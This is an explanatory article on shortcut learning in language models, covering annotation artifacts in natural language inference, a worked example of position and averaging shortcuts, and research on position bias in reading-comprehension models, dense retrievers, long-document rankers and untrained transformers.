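# Shortcut learning in language models: position bias, over-averaging and failures of generalisation

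## What is shortcut learning, and how can position or averaging be a shortcut?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system learns a rule that gives right answers on its training data but is not the one the task's designers intended. The rule works while new inputs resemble the training data, but fails when they differ. Researchers have documented the problem in systems that recognise objects, diagnose disease from X-rays and process text. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can learn shortcuts because training only adjusts their parameters until the output fits the examples, and many rules can fit the same examples. For instance, a model can rely on the position of a piece of text instead of its content, or average many pieces of text when the right answer depends on one.

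### Shortcuts and intended rules

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut by narrowing down the set of rules that map inputs to answers. Only some rules fit the training examples. Some of these don't fit new examples from the same source because they have overfitted, meaning that they depend on quirks of individual training examples. A shortcut fits both sets of examples but fails on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data, while the intended rule works on all three.

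In a toy experiment from the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features separated the two categories: shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network relied on location instead of shape, which is what people use. Its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer indicated the category.

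A test set from the same source could not have exposed this. Researchers usually shuffle the available data and set part of it aside for testing, so the test examples contain the same regularities as the training examples, including accidental ones. Two rules that agree on every input the source can produce will get the same score on any test from that source, however large, and rules that disagree only on rare inputs will get nearly the same score. Telling them apart requires an anti-shortcut example, on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and somebody usually has to suspect the shortcut before building one.

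Which rule counts as the shortcut depends on the task as well as the data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of photographs of land birds and water birds in which the background predicts the kind of bird. If a classifier is meant to go by the bird's own features, the link between background and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general. If the classifier is meant to go by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's features are spurious. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses "shortcut" for the unreliable correlation itself, whereas Geirhos and colleagues use it for the rule that exploits the correlation.

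### Early cases in language

The first well-studied shortcuts in language processing came from natural language inference, where a system must decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer depends on both sentences. But in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypothesis alone, and it did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets. On SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs, it scored 69%, compared with 34% for the most common label.

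Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found much the same (67% on SNLI, and about 53% on its more varied successor MultiNLI) and traced the clues to the way people had written the data. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one sentence that followed from it, one that might be true and one that was false. Adding a negation is a quick way to write a false sentence, so words like "nobody" and "never" came to predict contradiction. Sentences that might be true ran longer, because a quick way to write one is to add a purpose or a cause. DIIN, one of the stronger models of the time, did receive the premise, but it scored 93.4% on the SNLI test pairs that the premise-blind classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. Some of that gap may exist because the other pairs are harder, but its size suggests that DIIN relied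 on the same clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar clues in sentence pairs written by language models instead of crowd workers.

Other models did use both sentences but mostly checked whether they shared words. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, even though it contains the same words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs in MultiNLI that supported the rule "answer yes if the first sentence contains every word of the second" and only 261 that contradicted it. They then built a test set, HANS, in which this rule and its narrower variants fail on half of the pairs. Four models, including the transformer BERT, were nearly perfect where the rule gave the right answer, but where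 it gave the wrong one they mostly scored under 10%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Expert annotators averaged 97% on a sample of HANS.

That paper already raised the question of whether the data or the architecture was to blame, and it gives evidence for both. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, although earlier work had shown that it could tell subjects from objects. The training data had apparently not made clear that the distinction mattered for this task. But after training on the same data, a model that used parse trees did better than two others on some of the failing cases, so the architecture mattered too.

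Models with similar scores on an ordinary test can generalise very differently. In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MultiNLI pairs, but their scores on the subject–object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

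BERT with ordinary training still scores roughly 1% to 10% on the three kinds of HANS pair where word overlap is misleading, according to *UNMASK* (2026). GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, scored 82% on HANS as a whole with no training on the task, compared with 52% for the BERT model tested in the same paper, *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025). The overall score includes pairs where word overlap gives the right answer, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o does on the misleading ones.

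### A worked example

Suppose the task is to report the starred number in a list, and the training lists are (2, 5\*, 8), (1, 4\*, 7) and (3, 6\*, 9). The intended rule is "take the starred item", but "take the second item" fits just as well because the star is always in second place. "Take the mean" also fits, because the means of the lists are 5, 4 and 6. The table compares the three rules on the training lists and on four new ones.

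| List | Take the starred item | Take the second item | Take the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5\*, 8), training | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 4\*, 7), training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 6\*, 9), training | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (4, 7\*, 10), new | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| (1, 7\*, 4), new | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| (2\*, 5, 8), new | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| (9\*, 2, 1), new | 9 | 2 | 4 |

The list (4, 7\*, 10) follows the training pattern. The starred number, the middle number and the mean are all 7, so all three rules give the correct answer, as they would on a thousand more lists like it. On (1, 7\*, 4), taking the mean gives the wrong answer, 4, but choosing the middle number is still correct. On (2\*, 5, 8), both shortcuts give the same wrong answer, 5, so the list can't show which one a model uses. Of these lists, only (9\*, 2, 1) gives a different answer for each rule, with 9 for the starred number, 2 for the middle number and 4 for the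 mean.

"Take the second item" and "take the mean" are also special cases of the same weighted average. In every training list the numbers rise by 3, so the list has the form (m − 3, m, m + 3) and the right answer is m. If each outer item has weight p and the middle item has weight 1 − 2p, the weighted average is m for any p. Setting p = 0 gives "take the second item", and p = 1/3 gives the mean. On (9\*, 2, 1) the same average is 2 + 6p, which lies between 2 and 5 for any p from 0 to 1/2, so it never reaches 9. The training lists therefore give a model no reason to prefer taking the second item to averaging all three, and no fixed weighting by position that fits them gives the right answer on the new list.

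Formal definitions differ on whether position is a spurious feature in the starred lists. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core feature and a spurious one, which adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides during training but not during use. This definition does not apply to the starred lists because the star already fixes the answer, so position adds no information even in training. Yet a model can still learn to rely on position. The definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* covers this case because whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, however strong the correlation is.

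Real training data are rarely this lopsided, but the skew can be large. In SQuAD, a widely used reading test, 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions have their answers in the first sentence of the passage, according to *Look at the First Sentence* (2020).

### How a transformer combines its input

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models then process these vectors with a transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. Inside a transformer, tokens exchange information through attention heads. A head uses learned matrices to compute three further vectors for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then updates token i in three steps:

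$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(e_{im})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The first step multiplies the query of token i by the key of each token j to get a raw score, the attention logit. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of the key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with d. The second step, the softmax function, turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The third step adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to a memory that retrieves items by their content. The comparison fits when one weight is close to 1, but otherwise the head returns a mixture of values.

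A single attention head can carry out any of the three rules from the starred lists. In this example, the list is (9\*, 2, 1), each item's value is the number itself, and we ignore all other tokens. If the star gives its item a score of 4 and the other items score 0, the weights are about 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018, and the output is about 8.7, close to the intended 9. If being in second place gives an item the score of 4 instead, the output is about 2.1. If all three scores are equal, each weight is 1/3 and the output is the mean, 4. Training has to determine which property of a token raises its score, and by how much.

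Models that write text from left to right add a causal mask to this calculation. The mask sets the score to minus infinity whenever token j comes after token i, which makes the weight exactly zero. Each token therefore draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can use only itself and the last can use the whole input.

The attention formula doesn't depend on token order. Without a mask, shuffling the tokens would leave each token's result unchanged, and the model couldn't express "take the second item". Transformers therefore usually include a positional encoding. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector according to its absolute position. Many later models encode relative position instead. For example, rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to position, so that the attention score depends on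 the distance between two tokens.

A layer runs several attention heads in parallel, then passes each token's vector separately through a small feed-forward network. The original transformer had eight heads per layer and six layers in each of its two halves. A residual connection around each step adds the step's input to its output, so a token's own content can survive even when a head blends everything it receives. From the second layer on, tokens draw on vectors that already mix in other tokens, and the blending compounds. When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, they noted its "reduced effective resolution due to averaging attention-weighted positions" and proposed multiple heads to counteract this.

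### Learned rules, built-in tendencies and computational limits

Writers on language models often use "shortcut" loosely for three different things. The first is a rule that a model learned because it predicted the training answers, such as "take the second item". The second is a tendency that comes from the architecture, regardless of the training data. The third is a limit on what attention can compute over long inputs. Only the first is a shortcut in the strict sense of Geirhos and colleagues, because only that rule was learned for its success on the training data.

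The different senses of "shortcut" are easy to confuse. For example, the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts as shortcuts both the patterns that a model picks up from examples in its prompt and the preferences that it already has, including a preference for options in first or last place. It lists the model's training, skewed examples in the prompt and the model's size as causes, but not architecture.

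Controlled experiments suggest that position bias, in which a model's accuracy depends on where content appears even though its position should not matter, can arise without a positional shortcut in the training data. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small attention-only networks on a lookup task. Each input contained eight labelled items followed by a query that matched at least one of them, and the network had to give the matching item's label. In one experiment, the matching item was equally likely to appear in any position, but the trained networks still favoured earlier items, and more layers strengthened this preference. Work on untrained networks also supports this conclusion. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) reports a preference for the two ends of the input before any training, and Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues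 (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, derive such profiles from the mask, the residual connections and the positional encoding.

A built-in tendency can also determine which shortcut a model learns. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues put the matching item either first or last throughout training. Networks with positional encodings learned to favour both ends, but a network with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned to favour only the beginning, which the mask already favours. These were tiny two-layer networks, so the result shows that data and architecture can interact in this way, but not how strongly they do so in a large language model.

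"Over-averaging" here means blending many tokens' contributions when the right answer depends on only one or a few. The term is not settled, and researchers also write about dispersion, over-mixing, rank collapse and dilution, which overlap but are not identical. Over-averaging is a shortcut when a model blends because blending fitted the training data, as the mean does in the starred lists, but it can also arise without a shortcut. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) call a function sharp if its output depends on a fixed number of inputs, however many there are. Finding the maximum and reporting the starred number are both sharp, but taking the average is not. They prove that with bounded scores every attention weight must shrink towards zero as the input grows, an effect they call dispersion. For example, a score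 of 4 gives the starred item a weight of 0.965 among three items, but only about 0.05 among a thousand.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of such a limit. Mohsenvand trained networks to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16. One network, which compared priorities and then combined the comparisons in a soft count, fell to 42% accuracy on sets of 4,096. Mohsenvand then replaced the soft count with a hard one without changing the trained weights. Accuracy rose to at least 99.96% at every set size, which shows that the network had learned the right comparisons and that the errors came from the soft count.

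Similar wrong answers can therefore need different remedies. A model that answers 4 to (9\*, 2, 1) may have learned to output the mean. Training it on lists with less regular numbers and the star in varied positions would make that rule fit the data poorly. A model that finds the star anywhere in a short list but drifts towards the average in a list of thousands has learned the intended rule, so training it on more short lists with the star in varied positions would help little.

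## How does skewed training data teach a model to rely on position?

Researchers can reproduce the starred-list problem in real text by keeping only training examples whose answers appear in the same position. If a model trained on these examples fails when answers appear elsewhere, but the same model does well when trained instead on an equal number of randomly chosen examples, the selection must have caused the failure.

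### Answers only in the first sentence

The classic experiment of this kind, *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020), used SQuAD, a reading test that pairs each question with a passage containing the answer. The models picked each answer out of the passage by giving every word one probability of being the answer's first word and another of being its last. Ko and colleagues kept only the questions with first-sentence answers, trained three models on them, and tested the models on SQuAD's ordinary development set, where answers can appear anywhere in the passage. The score, F1, measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

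BERT scored 37.48, compared with 85.06 when trained on a random sample of the same size. The lower-scoring model got 85.81 on development questions with answers in the first sentence and 12.12 on all the others.

Ko and colleagues then changed the passages in the skewed training set, either cutting everything after the first sentence or shuffling the sentences. The table gives F1 on the ordinary development set.

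| Training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the same size | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| First-sentence answers only | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| The same, cut after the first sentence | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |
| The same, with sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

Shuffling scatters the answers through the passage, so it's easy to see why it works. It is more surprising that cutting works, because a model trained on the cut passages never sees an answer outside the first sentence, yet it does well on full passages with answers further down. Lack of practice with later answers therefore can't explain most of the failure. The damage came from later sentences that were present in training but never contained the answer. Favouring early words helps a model separate right answers from wrong ones much less when those sentences are removed.

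BiDAF is a recurrent network, so this shortcut doesn't depend on the transformer's design. XLNet, which encodes relative rather than absolute positions, lost 43 points, somewhat less than BERT. The precision of the cue also mattered. When Ko and colleagues instead chose training questions with answers in the second, third or fourth sentence, BERT scored 43.14, 52.89 and 58.01, even though these training sets were smaller. Sentence lengths vary, so it is harder to predict where the fourth sentence starts than where the second does, and position is a less precise cue to the answer's location.

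Cutting passages to one sentence and shuffling their sentences are both unsatisfactory remedies. A model can't learn to combine several sentences if each passage has only one or the sentences are out of order. Patterns at the level of single words could also remain after either change.

### Removing the reward for using position

The remedy in the same paper leaves the passages alone and changes what the model gains from learning the shortcut. It starts from a fixed "bias model" that knows only how often training answers fall in each place and never reads the text. During training, the method combines the bias model's value b for each word with the learner's own probability p:

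$$\hat p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_i + \log b_i) = \frac{p_i\, b_i}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

This combination is called a product of experts. Training compares the combined prediction with the correct answer but adjusts only the learner. At test time, the learner is used without the bias model.

This should work because the bias model weakens the training signal that pushes the learner towards the first sentence. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct word, the total upward push on the scores of first-sentence words is 1 − P, where P is the probability that the combined prediction already puts on that sentence. If the bias model makes P close to 1, favouring the first sentence more strongly barely reduces the loss. The learner can still reduce the loss by identifying which words in that sentence answer the question, which requires reading it.

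In practice, the plain product raised BERT's score only from 37.48 to 42.24, because Ko and colleagues' bias model favoured the first sentence only weakly. They set log b to 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others, which multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word by e, or about 2.7. Suppose a passage has 100 words, 20 of them in the first sentence, and the learner still gives every word the same probability. Without the bias model, P is 0.2 and the push towards the first sentence is 0.8. With it, P rises to about 0.4 and the push falls to about 0.6, so about three quarters of the push towards the shortcut remains.

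A second version multiplies the bias term by a weight that the network learns:

$$\hat p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p_i + g(X)\, \log b_i)$$

Here X is the learner's internal representation of the question and passage, and g turns it into a positive weight. Because every training answer is in the first sentence, a larger weight makes the combined prediction more accurate, so training tends to raise it. The weight averaged 7.42 for BERT. At that value the bias model multiplies the odds by about 1,670 instead of 2.7, and the push in the 100-word example falls to roughly 0.002. BERT's F1 recovered to 81.64 overall and was 79.79 on questions whose answers lay outside the first sentence.

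The method lowered BERT's score on first-sentence answers by less than a point, but lowered XLNet's by about five and BiDAF's by about six. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the weighted version raised the score of BERT trained on first-sentence answers from 27.99 to 44.50, still far below the 69.94 it reached with the full, larger training set. The method also requires someone to know in advance that position is the problem and to write down the positional rule, which is not possible for every shortcut.

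### Moving the evidence in search models

A model that answers by marking start and end positions in a text may learn a positional rule unusually easily, because its answer is itself a pair of positions. Dense retrievers, which search large collections of documents, do not output positions. They turn each document and each query into a single vector, and rank documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Yet they often miss documents whose relevant part comes late. Most earlier explanations focused on architecture, although the bias also occurs in retrievers without a causal mask.

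Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, manipulated the training data. They split Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had a language model write queries that only one part could answer. Three other models scored each query against all three parts, and Yu and colleagues kept the query only if all three models clearly preferred the intended part. About 481,000 of 2.9 million queries passed. From these they drew four training sets of about 41,000 examples each, with the same mix of document lengths. One set had only queries about the beginning of the document, one only the middle and one only the end, while the fourth had equal numbers of each. They trained eight pretrained models on each set. Only some of these models had causal masks, and they differed in positional encoding, with one having none.

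Yu and colleagues expected shortcut learning in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. Training rewards any feature of the vectors that helps to match a query to its document. If every query is about the opening third, a vector that summarises only that third will do. From this they derived four predictions:

- Reversing the link between position and relevance should reverse the preference.
- Removing the link should even out performance across positions without lowering the average much.
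- The preference should be visible in the vectors as well as in the rankings.
- Where the data and a model's earlier tendency conflict, the data should win.

The first prediction held for the rankings of all eight models. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, is typical. On questions answered within the first 100 characters of a passage it scored 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. On questions answered after the first 500 characters the order switched, with 0.407 and 0.702. (The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the relevant document moves up the top ten.)

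Text at the start of an article also differs in content from text at the end, so the models might have learned to prefer introductory content rather than early positions. To separate these explanations, Yu and colleagues tested two of the models after moving the same third of a document to the beginning, middle or end, without changing the query or the rest of the text. In models with skewed training, position accounted for 67% to 98% of the variation in average scores between conditions, compared with at most about 2% after balanced training. Qwen3-0.6B, trained only on the English data, showed the same preferences on 66,639 Korean questions written by people, which suggests that the wording of machine-written queries did not cause them.

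Balanced training also made scores more even across positions, consistent with the second prediction. Yu and colleagues measured unevenness as 1 minus the ratio of the lowest to the highest score across positions, so 0 means position makes no difference. For Qwen3-0.6B on the short passages, unevenness was 0.395 after training on beginnings and 0.068 after balanced training, while the average score rose from 0.546 to 0.655. Across models and tests, balancing cut unevenness by 56% to 87% compared with the worst of the three skewed sets. Ordinary training data are less skewed than that, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

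Yu and colleagues also kept the skewed data but removed the position signal, by fixing BERT's positional vectors at zero. The model then showed almost no preference for beginnings or ends, and retrieval still worked. The model with no positional encoding did learn the bias, but it had a causal mask, from which a network can infer position.

The evidence on the other two predictions is more mixed. Yu and colleagues moved a relevant passage through a document and measured how similar the document's vector was to the query's. In five of the eight models, similarity clearly peaked at the position favoured by the training data. GPT-2-medium's vectors stayed closest to the query when the passage came last, even after training on data where the relevant text came at the beginning. The pretrained models' initial preferences were also mostly weak, so the training data's ability to override them is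 limited evidence that it could override a strong preference. Whether transformers have such preferences before any training is a separate question.

Removing a positional shortcut can lower a model's score on a standard benchmark. On FEVER, a fact-checking collection whose evidence is mostly near the start of documents, retrievers trained on the beginnings of documents averaged 0.491, while those with balanced training averaged 0.357. On SciFact, where evidence is more spread out, the balanced retrievers scored higher, averaging 0.393 compared with 0.351. A developer who compared them only on FEVER would pick a model with the shortcut.

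### Long documents, where debiasing helped little

The same problem can make long-input models look unnecessary. In *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking*, Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 long-document ranking transformers with models that read only the first 512 tokens. On three standard collections, reading further improved the average score by 5% at most. Either the models couldn't use the rest of the document or it contained little useful information.

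The collections were heavily skewed towards relevant passages near the start of documents. *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding* (2022), an earlier version of the study, matched relevant passages to their places in documents from MS MARCO, a large set of web search queries that developers often use for training. About 86% of the passages began within the first 477 tokens. The figure was 84% in a smaller set where crowd workers had marked the positions, so the skew is not just a product of the matching method.

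Boytsov and colleagues then built a collection called FarRelevant, in which each relevant document contains exactly one relevant passage, which never begins within the first 512 tokens. They scored rankings by the average of 1 divided by the relevant document's rank, which comes to 0.052 if the top 100 documents are in random order. The earlier version of the paper included five models that take long inputs directly and were trained on ordinary MS MARCO data. Longformer scored 0.233 and the other four scored between 0.069 and 0.126. The simpler search system that supplied the candidate documents scored 0.207, so four of the five models made its ranking worse. In the 2025 version, RankGPT, which uses a general-purpose language model to do the ranking, also performed at chance with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Boytsov and colleagues suspect overfitting to early positions, but this is harder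 to establish for commercial models, whose training data are not public.

One design reached 0.297, a comparatively good result, without new training. It splits a document into short chunks, scores each one separately and takes the highest score. Because it scores late and early chunks the same way, it has less opportunity to learn that only the beginning matters.

The models that read the whole document can learn to use its later parts. After further training on 50,000 FarRelevant queries, Longformer's score rose from 0.233 to 0.399 and MOSAIC's from 0.120 to 0.397, both above the 0.328 that the chunk-based design reached with the same training. But answers never appear early in FarRelevant's training or test documents, so these gains don't show that the models stopped relying on position.

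Boytsov and colleagues also tried to debias the training data, but with "limited success". In *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (2021), Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues debiased shorter texts by cutting each passage at a random word and swapping the two pieces. If every cutting point is equally likely, each word is equally likely to land in any position, so answers end up spread almost evenly through the passage.

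### Why did changing the data work in one case and barely in the other?

The gains from training on FarRelevant make it unlikely that the rankers simply lacked the ability. The effect of debiasing may instead depend on what it balances. Yu and colleagues wrote new queries about the middles and ends of intact documents, so their retrievers had to extract information from every part of an article. A method that only rearranges text, such as cutting and swapping, keeps the old queries. Most MS MARCO queries concern the opening of a document, and they would still concern that text after it moved. An opening usually introduces the subject and may be recognisable wherever it appears. A ranker could therefore learn to rely on the introduction instead of the first words. That strategy would fit the rearranged documents just as well, but it would fail on FarRelevant, whose documents are made of randomly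 chosen passages. This would limit any debiasing that moved text without adding new queries. Yu and colleagues found some evidence that position and content can be entangled in this way. In Qwen3-0.6B trained on beginnings, the kind of content accounted for 28% of the variation in the experiment that moved text around.

Work on ranking short lists fits this explanation. In *listwise reranking*, a language model puts a set of passages in order, and it tends to rank passages near the end of the input too low. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) combines training on lists in which each passage appears equally often in different positions with giving more weight in the loss to positions where relevant passages are rare. Both methods reduced the bias. Reordering separate passages leaves each one intact, so there are no clues to a passage's original position,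 such as a displaced introduction. But the experiments only covered lists of 20 passages, and longer lists may be harder.

The tests also differ. Yu and colleagues' balanced training set included evidence from all three thirds of the document, so their tests covered only evidence positions that were included in training. FarRelevant removes early evidence and replaces natural documents with assembled ones. The rankers' failure there could come partly from the unfamiliar documents rather than from position. Training Boytsov and colleagues' rankers on queries written for each part of a document, and then testing them on FarRelevant, would help to separate these explanations.

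## Does the transformer favour some positions before any training?

The retrievers that Yu and colleagues trained all started from pretrained models, so they aren't evidence of what a transformer favours before any training. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any preference it has must come from its design. In such networks, tokens near the start of the input influence the output more than later ones, except for the last token, which also has a large influence. It is less clear how much of this pattern survives training.

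"Influence" here means how much a small change to an input token's vector would change the model's output at the last token, where it predicts the next word. A token can have a lot of influence without helping the model answer correctly.

### How the causal mask favours early tokens

Under a causal mask, early tokens can reach the output by more routes than later ones. In a model with two attention layers and no residual connections, the first of four tokens has four routes, because its information can move to any of the four tokens in the first layer and from there to the fourth token in the second. The second token has three routes, the third has two and the fourth has one. With ten layers, the counts are 220, 55, 10 and 1.

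Wu and colleagues proved what happens as such a network gets deeper. If its weight matrices stay within certain bounds, softmax gives every permitted token at least some minimum attention weight ε, whatever the tokens say. For any token j after the first, the share of influence after t + 1 layers is then at most

$$C\,(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t$$

where C is a constant below 1. This shrinks exponentially with depth, and since the shares add up to 1, the first token ends up with all the influence. Letting each token see only a fixed number of preceding tokens slows the process but doesn't stop it.

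Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens pull the other way. One of them, the decay mask, lowers the attention logit by m for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues showed that the influence of a token x places back is then proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts the routes and grows with distance, while the second shrinks with distance. Their product peaks at about x = t/(e^m − 1). With m = 0.8, the value in Wu and colleagues' experiments, the peak is about 5 tokens back for t = 6 and 49 tokens back for t = 60, so added depth moves the peak towards the start of the sequence. They found a similar but weaker decay for rotary encoding, though they analysed only its slowly rotating components.

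In pretrained language models, the first token doesn't have all the influence, however deep the model is. The theorem leaves out residual connections, which carry each token's own vector past the attention layers.

### An untrained network as repeated averaging

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Borun Chowdhury adds residual connections and works out the influence of each position exactly. The derivation starts from the attention logits. In a network with random weights, queries and keys have no systematic relation to each other, so the logits are close to zero and softmax treats all permitted tokens alike. Token i therefore gives a weight of about 1/i to each of the i tokens it can see. For four tokens, the attention weights form the matrix

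$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of M shows where one token gets its information. The derivation leaves out the other parts of the network that change the vectors, because they work the same way at every position. Stacking H attention layers then amounts to raising M to the power H, and the last row of the result gives each token's influence on the final token.

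With two layers, the last row of M² is the average of the four rows of M. The first token's influence is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 25/48, and the fourth token's is only (1/4)/4 = 3/48. To include residual connections, Chowdhury replaces M with a mixture,

$$N = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha M$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it was, and α is the share that comes from attention. For an equal mixture, N² is (I + 2M + M²)/4. The residual path adds to the fourth token's influence on itself, which rises to (1 + 1/2 + 3/48)/4 = 75/192.

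| Token | Attention only | Half attention, half residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25/48 (52%) | 49/192 (26%) |
| 2 | 13/48 (27%) | 37/192 (19%) |
| 3 | 7/48 (15%) | 31/192 (16%) |
| 4 | 3/48 (6%) | 75/192 (39%) |

With attention alone, a token's influence falls from the first position to the last. Adding residual connections makes influence lowest at the third token and highest at the fourth.

For long inputs, a continuous formula is easier to use. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the input's length, so that x is near 0 at the start and 1 at the end. With one attention layer and no residual connections, influence is the same everywhere. With two, the last token averages over all positions z, and a token at z spreads its weight evenly over everything before it, at a density of 1/z. The influence at x is therefore the integral of 1/z from x to 1, which is ln(1/x). That is 4.6 at x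 = 0.01, 0.69 at the midpoint and 0.11 at x = 0.9. Repeating the step for H layers gives

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With residual connections, the formula becomes

$$\rho_H(x) = (1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{(\ln 1/x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

We can read this as tracing influence backwards from the last token. At each layer, the trace either stays where it is through the residual path, with probability 1 − α, or follows attention to a random position between the start and its current place, with probability α. The first term covers traces that never jump, which δ places at the last token. The sum covers traces that jump r times.

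Each jump typically divides the distance from the start by about 2.7, so about eight jumps are enough to reach the first token of a 2,048-token input. In a 24-layer network without residual connections, every trace jumps 24 times and nearly all of them end at the first token, as Wu and colleagues' theorem predicts. With residual connections, where a trace ends depends heavily on α. If α is 1/2, a trace jumps 12 times on average, and the chance that it never jumps is about 6 in 100 million. If α is 1/20, that chance is 29%.

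Under the formula, influence is also lowest just before the last token, not in the middle, because every term in the sum either stays flat or falls as x grows. Influence then jumps at the last token, as in the four-token example. Herasimchyk and colleagues contrast this one-token spike with the broader rise towards the end that they find in pretrained models. The difference matters for the usual test of long-input retrieval, in which a question follows a series of documents. The last token there belongs to the question or to the prompt's closing words, so its extra influence gives the last document no advantage.

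### Measurements on untrained models

Chowdhury checked the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model from Alibaba, with random weights and inputs of 2,048 tokens. Chowdhury added up the model's scores for all possible next tokens and measured how strongly the total responded to small changes in each input vector. Influence was high at the start, low afterwards and very high at the last token. The theoretical and measured profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99, but rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so any curve that fell steadily until the last token would score well. A second measure, which does account for the curve's shape, is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other. This was only 2% of the input's length. However, α was fitted, so the match doesn't show that the theory can predict how strong the bias will be.

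Removing rotary encoding hardly changed the profile (the rank correlation between the two versions was also 0.99). According to the theory, this is because a random query or key that is equally likely to point in any direction remains so after the encoding rotates it. The encoding can therefore affect attention systematically only after training has given queries and keys some structure. Untrained versions of two GPT-2 models, which use absolute positional encodings, had the same kind of profile.

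The paper also describes a "dead zone" in the middle of the input, where influence is of order 1/(H − 1)!, or about 4 × 10⁻²³ for 24 layers. But this factor applies to traces that jump in every layer. Residual connections also allow traces with only one or two jumps, which reach the middle much more easily. In the untrained Qwen2 model, the highest influence was about 100 times the lowest, which is a large difference but far smaller than a factorial one.

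Chowdhury doesn't claim that the bias can't be overcome or that this measure of influence predicts retrieval accuracy. The measure describes how the output changes when one vector changes slightly. Answering a question may require the model to recognise a relevant sentence and attend to it strongly, which a network with random weights can't do at any position.

Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, may also create a recency bias. Chowdhury's theory omits layer normalisation because it treats every position alike, but it can interact with the causal mask. In *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a network without learned weights or positional encodings. After one layer of causal attention, each token's vector contains a little of every token before it, so the vectors of later tokens are more similar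 to each other. Once normalisation has removed differences in vector length, this similarity raises their attention logits in the second layer.

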